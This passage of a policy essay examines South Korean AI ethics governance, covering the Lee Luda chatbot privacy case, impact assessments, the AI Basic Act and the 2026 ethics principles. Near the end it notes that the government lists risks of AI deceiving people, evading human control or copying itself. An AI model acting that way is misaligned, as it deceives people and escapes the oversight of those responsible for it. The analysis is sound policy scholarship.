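A more serious problem is that fear of protest gives officials a reason to listen only to people who can protest. A million citizens can fill central Seoul, but teenagers with a police record probably won't. They are also the most likely to know why they were out after midnight. The better argument for including them, which applies whether or not they could make trouble, is that they know things the engineers don't and that it is unfair to restrict people's lives without hearing them.

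It is also hard to consult people about technology they can't picture. In his 2024 brief, Lee reported that KISTEP's AI assessment that year would focus on applications whose effects ordinary citizens could easily grasp, such as medical AI and humanoid robots. This makes for a better discussion, but a system that quietly scores teenagers for risk is much harder to picture than a robot, and it may need public scrutiny more.

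### Bias and collaboration

Lee told the Rathenau Instituut that too much of the discussion revolved around biased AI, though he did not want to deny the problem. He argued that people are biased without meaning to be, and that AI can help them learn about their own biases.

He illustrated this with the writer Malcolm Gladwell, an opponent of racism whose skin, Lee said, reacted more strongly to black people than to white people in an experiment. Lee may have been thinking of a test in Gladwell's book *Blink* that measures how quickly people press keys rather than how their skin reacts. Neither version involves AI, so the example supports the premise that people have unconscious biases, but not the further claim that AI is a good way to find them.

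A better example for that claim would be a company that trains a system on 20 years of its managers' hiring decisions. An auditor can give the system the same application a thousand times, changing only the name, and see whether the score changes. Nobody could run this test on a manager, who would soon notice the repetition. If the system's score does change, the company has learned something about its managers.

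But the system may already be rejecting people while the company learns. In *Shaping AI*, the report of a two-day workshop at the Goethe-Institut in Seoul, Choi (2025) warns that AI can reproduce or strengthen bias. A prejudiced manager affects one department, but a system trained on that manager's decisions can affect every applicant. Lee's hope of discovering human bias through AI also depends on first examining the AI for bias, which is the kind of work he thought was getting too much attention.

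His view has held up better as a remark about the balance of the debate. In the 2024 brief, he recalled that before ChatGPT most people in AI ethics thought the important thing was to build unbiased and trustworthy systems, and paid little attention to educating the people who use them. He thought the debate had since broadened, and that diversity now came up more often than transparency or explainability. By diversity he largely meant designing AI with different groups of users in mind. This overlaps with the concern about bias, so the debate has partly returned to a subject he wanted it to focus on less.

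Lee also wanted more discussion of how people and AI can work together, which he said was the only way to get the greatest benefits from AI. Experiments give this limited support. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do worse than this when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something. Working together also tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, collaboration on decisions will become harder to justify by its accuracy as AI improves.

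Lee's "only" is therefore too strong. A person who overrules a more accurate system out of pride, or because the screen is confusing, only adds errors. The delinquency project suggests a more defensible version of his view, in which people choose the aim, test whether the measure fits it, and then let the AI do the work it does better than they do.

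## From voluntary standards to assessment and law

In December 2020, the same week the government adopted the standards, a Seoul start-up called ScatterLab released Lee Luda (이루다), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old university student. More than 750,000 people used it within a month. In early January users complained that it made racist and homophobic remarks and insulted disabled people, and ScatterLab soon took it offline.

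### The Lee Luda case

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, opened an investigation on 12 January 2021. *South Korea*, by the American think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the findings. ScatterLab had trained the chatbot, Lee Luda, on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had sent on KakaoTalk, the country's most popular messaging app. The company had collected the messages through two of its other apps and made no effort to remove names, phone numbers or addresses. Lee Luda's replies came from a database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, so a user could receive a sentence that a real woman had sent to her boyfriend.

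ScatterLab relied on a clause about "new service development" in the terms people accepted when they logged in to the two apps. The regulator decided nobody could have guessed from those words that their private messages would go into a chatbot. The company had also posted 1,431 of the messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

The case most clearly touched four of the ten requirements in the 2020 standards: privacy, data management, transparency and diversity. But the regulator penalised ScatterLab under the Personal Information Protection Act. It found eight violations and in April 2021 imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or roughly 15 cents for each person whose messages the company used. All eight violations concerned personal data, so the insults brought the company bad publicity but no penalty.

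ScatterLab had built most of the system before the government adopted the 2020 standards, so it would be unfair to conclude from this case that companies ignore voluntary codes. The case is better evidence about what happens after harm occurs. The standards covered the insults as well as the data but gave nobody the power to investigate or punish either, whereas a regulator could enforce the narrower privacy law.

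### Self-checklists

The regulator also offered AI companies a self-checklist on personal data and visits from advisers. In 2022 the science ministry and KISDI produced a draft checklist for the ten requirements, as the ministry had promised in 2020. A self-checklist turns a general requirement into questions that a company answers about its own product.

This helps against carelessness. A developer who has to answer "Did you remove the names?" before posting messages on GitHub may well go back and remove them. It helps much less when the company has an interest in a generous answer. ScatterLab could have pointed to its clause and sincerely ticked "yes" when asked whether users had agreed to this use of their messages, so someone outside the company had to read the clause and disagree.

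### UNESCO's two assessments

Yi's 2024 brief for the Korean National Commission for UNESCO is about outside assessment. To help countries carry out its Recommendation, UNESCO published two tools in 2023: a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for particular AI systems.

UNESCO developed its readiness assessment because many member states, when commenting on the draft Recommendation, agreed with its aims but said they lacked the money or administrative capacity to act on them. The assessment is designed to identify what a country lacks. It has five general questions, such as which ministry is responsible for AI, and 30 indicators covering law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and infrastructure. A team of UNESCO staff, officials, academics and people from the private sector writes a report with proposals for filling the gaps.

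By Lee's count, Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal had finished the assessment, and it was under way in 51 other countries. He thought the Netherlands was the only one of these countries that could be called technologically advanced. He saw no pressing reason for South Korea to join them, because it already had an AI strategy and was about to set up a national AI committee. He added that leading countries may find the assessment a nuisance, since its conclusions could contradict their own plans.

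This explains why governments avoid the assessment, but it is less convincing as a justification. A finding that contradicts the national strategy might be the most useful one in the report. Lee seems to have partly accepted this, because he later suggested that South Korea could use the readiness tools of UNESCO and the World Bank to find its own weak points. He objected more to the formal procedure than to the questions.

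An ethical impact assessment starts by identifying the scope of the review, the risk of harm, the people responsible for the project and the others who should have a say. The assessors then consider safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public understanding. They can do this before or after release, but Lee thought the design stage was best. The company behind Lee Luda could easily have asked at that stage where the messages came from, but the question arose after release and the company lost its product.

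### Three Korean assessments

Lee identified three Korean efforts of this kind, all of which he presented as part of the country's record in carrying out the Recommendation.

| | KISDI | KISTEP | National Information Society Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Ethical impact assessment | Annual technology assessment | Social impact assessment |
| Basis | Science ministry project | Framework Act on Science and Technology | Article 56 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization |
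| Subject | AI products and services | In 2024, trustworthy and safe AI | AI services: health and finance in 2023, education and transport in 2024 |
| What it examines | Effects on the ten requirements | Economic, social, legal, environmental and gender effects | Effects on society |
| Method | Expert analysis in four steps | Expert analysis and public discussion | Surveys and long interviews, with ordinary citizens added in 2024 |

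KISDI's assessment follows most directly from the 2020 standards. The assessors choose a product or service, do a basic analysis, assess its effects, and write a report with policy proposals. To assess the effects, they compare the service with the ten requirements, identify its good and bad effects, and look for ways to increase the good ones and reduce the bad. KISDI published a draft framework in November 2023 and a final version in 2024, with a trial on a real service to follow.

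The ten requirements now have a practical use they had lacked, because under this method someone other than the company applies them. Their main gap remains, since a reviewer could go through all ten without questioning the system's goal.

The other two assessments could partly fill this gap. KISTEP brings in citizens, who may ask why anyone wants the system, and the National Information Society Agency interviews people who know the services well. But Lee did not describe any of the three bodies as having the power to keep a bad service off the market.

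### Lee's advice

Lee wrote that the government's assessment should be a "helper" (도우미) that shows companies where they fall short and how to improve, rather than giving them scores. He reasoned that rules were tightening around the world and Korean companies would have to meet them. In his view, the ultimate goal was for companies to become better at ethics and citizens better at understanding AI.

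There is a good case for this, because a company has more reason to reveal its problems to an assessor who will help it than to one who will publish a score. But users also need to know whether a service is any good, and they cannot learn that from private advice to the company. And a company that knowingly releases a flawed product does not lack help. In 2021 the privacy regulator both fined ScatterLab and offered advice to the rest of the industry.

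Lee advised lawmakers to reflect UNESCO's ethical impact assessment and the World Bank's readiness assessment for digital government in the AI bill then before the National Assembly. He also urged caution about rules that exist only in South Korea, because they would leave Korean companies with higher costs than their competitors.

This is in some tension with another remark in the same brief. Lee observed that the biggest AI companies may accept strict regulation because only they can afford to comply, so it works as "kicking away the ladder" (사다리 걷어차기) behind them. He thought they would still prefer no regulation, but that it is clever to help write the rules if they are coming anyway. If he is right, a country that follows international rules may adopt ones that suit its strongest competitors.

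Lee could answer that Korean exporters must obey those rules whatever the National Assembly does, so a second set at home would only add to their costs. That argument is convincing for exporters, but it doesn't apply to a small company in Daegu that sells only to Korean hospitals. A simpler domestic rule might be better for that company.

Lee's remaining advice was about education. Korean schools were keen to use generative AI, but he wanted the definition of AI literacy to include critical judgement as well as skill with the tools. He noted that the Recommendation extends such teaching to policymakers and officials.

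### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, four months after Lee's brief appeared. It merged 19 bills, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, and took effect on 22 January 2026. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in an article for the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, judged that the act mixes the European emphasis on rights with the American emphasis on industry, and leans towards industry.

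Article 27 provides for national AI ethics principles, which gave the successor to the 2020 standards a legal basis without making it binding. Article 35 requires businesses that offer products or services using "high-impact AI" to make an effort to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights beforehand. It also requires public bodies that want to use such AI to give priority to products that have gone through an impact assessment.

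High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in certain fields. The definition, translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), covers health care, nuclear safety, hiring, loans, school assessment and public decisions about citizens, among others. Companion chatbots are not in any of the listed fields, although the president can add more by decree. Article 35 would therefore probably not apply to Lee Luda even now.

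The Act matches Lee's advice in part. Companies have a duty to make an effort to carry out an impact assessment, which is closer to the help Lee had in mind than to an examination they can fail. But the assessment concerns fundamental rights, while UNESCO's also covers sustainability and public understanding. No article heading in the current English version (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) mentions readiness or literacy. Article 38, on surveys, statistics and indicators, comes closest to a readiness assessment. There is no sign that lawmakers used Lee's brief, and impact assessment was a common idea by then.

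Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar (2025), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, praised the Act's support for industry but argued that its labelling rules, computing thresholds and high-impact category would add more paperwork than accountability. The European Union's AI law also has labelling duties, a computing threshold and a category of high-risk systems, so it is not clear that these are the uniquely Korean burdens Lee had in mind.

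An American industry lobby whose members include Google and Amazon also objected. CCIA (2025) told the science ministry that its draft decree for applying the Act raised serious concerns, including over the impact assessment requirements. If strict rules help large companies by stopping smaller rivals from catching up, we might expect their lobby to welcome these requirements. Lee did allow that big companies still oppose rules they consider excessive, but the theory then predicts little about how they will respond, because it fits both support and opposition.

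### From the 2020 standards to the 2026 principles

The science ministry and KISDI began revising the 2020 standards in December 2025. Generative AI had spread since 2020, along with worries about copyright, job losses, worker surveillance and AI in hiring. According to Digital Today, an advisory committee of nine discussed the direction of the new text and a working group of eight drafted it. The members' fields included technology, law and philosophy.

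Philosophy is Lee's field, but the published accounts don't name the members, and the cover of the final text again names only "joint ministries". There is no evidence that Lee took part in the revision, so the 2026 principles can't be credited to him either.

The public's influence was greater this time, or at least more visible. The government took comments on a first draft for about six weeks, from 29 May to 8 July 2026, compared with less than three weeks in 2020. 최 (2026), in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*, reported that 116 written comments led the ministry to add accountability as a separate principle. The first draft had listed "trustworthiness of technology" as a value and sustainability as a principle. By August, sustainability had become a value and reliability a principle. The government approved the final text on 24 August.

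The 2026 principles consist of three values and seven principles, which this table pairs by subject with the older text. The government published no such pairing.

| 2020 standards | Nearest match in the 2026 principles |
|---|---|
| Humanity (highest value) | Human-centredness |
| Human dignity; human rights | Human dignity (value) |
| Common good; public benefit | Common good of society (value) |
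| Solidarity | Sustainability of humanity (value); fairness and inclusiveness |
| Fitness for purpose | Reliability |
| Privacy; data management | Privacy protection |
| Diversity | Fairness and inclusiveness |
| No harm; safety | Safety |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Transparency | Transparency |

Sustainability of humanity, the idea that future generations should share in AI's benefits, replaced fitness for purpose among the three highest commitments. The old idea remains in the lower-ranking reliability principle, under which AI should stay within its intended purpose and the permissions it has received. This is an improvement, because a company can check whether its software opened files without permission much more easily than it can check whether the software is a tool that human life needs.

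Humanity is no longer the highest value in the new text. The principle of human-centredness includes some of the same ideas in more concrete terms. Under it, AI should support people's judgement and creativity, people should be able to intervene, and nobody should encourage excessive dependence. The supplier of the widow's care robot would now have to ask whether its design was making her rely on it too much. But her grandson could hit the robot without violating anything in the new text, because it no longer includes the idea of preserving human character.

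The government's explanatory notes also list the risk that, as AI becomes more autonomous, it may intentionally deceive people, evade human control or copy itself. This conflicts with Lee's earlier claim that AI cannot deceive people.

### Users as responsible parties

The 2020 standards addressed users but gave them little to do. The 2026 notes list roles under every principle for suppliers, users, and government and society. Under these notes, users should check AI output against other sources where necessary, avoid entering other people's private conversations into AI, and not blame the AI for their own decisions. The pensioner with a smart speaker, who could not act on "minimise bias", should now bear in mind that the speaker's answers may be biased.

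Making users responsible could give companies an excuse. If a lonely man spends every night talking to a chatbot, its maker can say that he ignored the advice on dependence. The drafters anticipated this and wrote that dependence can come from a service's design as well as from users' attitudes. They also called for those with more influence to take more responsibility, which should normally mean the company.

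Another addition is that people who suffer harm should receive an effective remedy. Civil society groups had asked for stronger protection of rights and procedures for redress, as ZDNet Korea (2026) reported on 14 August. The clause partly meets this request, but because the text is non-binding, it gives victims no legal basis for a court claim.

### Criticism and the government's reply

Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, criticised the principles in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*. He called them a declaration of values, with no sanctions for ignoring them, and said their effect would depend on what each industry did with them. An industry official told the newspaper that companies "obviously need to do" most of the things in the principles anyway.

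The government has responded by promising more detailed help, including guidance based on real cases, self-checklists for particular sectors, and teaching materials. This would address the complaint about vagueness but not the one about lack of force. The ministry also promised checklists in 2020, and they still depend on companies filling them in honestly.

Choi Woo-seok, an official at the science ministry, offered a different defence, reported in Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released*. He said that further regulation will be unnecessary if people follow the principles properly. This bargain with companies can work only if they believe that regulation will follow if they ignore the principles. Lee Ju-hee, a member of parliament, made the prospect of regulation a little more credible by promising to monitor the principles and back them with legislation.

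Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, the company behind KakaoTalk, worried that a line on disclosing training data could influence future laws. The final notes still include an instruction for suppliers to provide information about the source and use of copyrighted material. The critics are probably wrong to treat the principles as mere words, since Kakao would have had little reason to object if they had no practical effect. That effect may come through later laws based on the principles.

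Public purchasing could give them force sooner. Participants at a forum in Seoul in October 2026 called for risk checks before public bodies adopt AI and monitoring afterwards, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 도입보다 중요한 건 신뢰”…서울형 AI 윤리 해법 찾는다*. Article 35 already directs those bodies to favour high-impact products that have undergone an impact assessment. A company that would ignore an ethics code may still pay for an assessment if it wants to sell to the city of Seoul.
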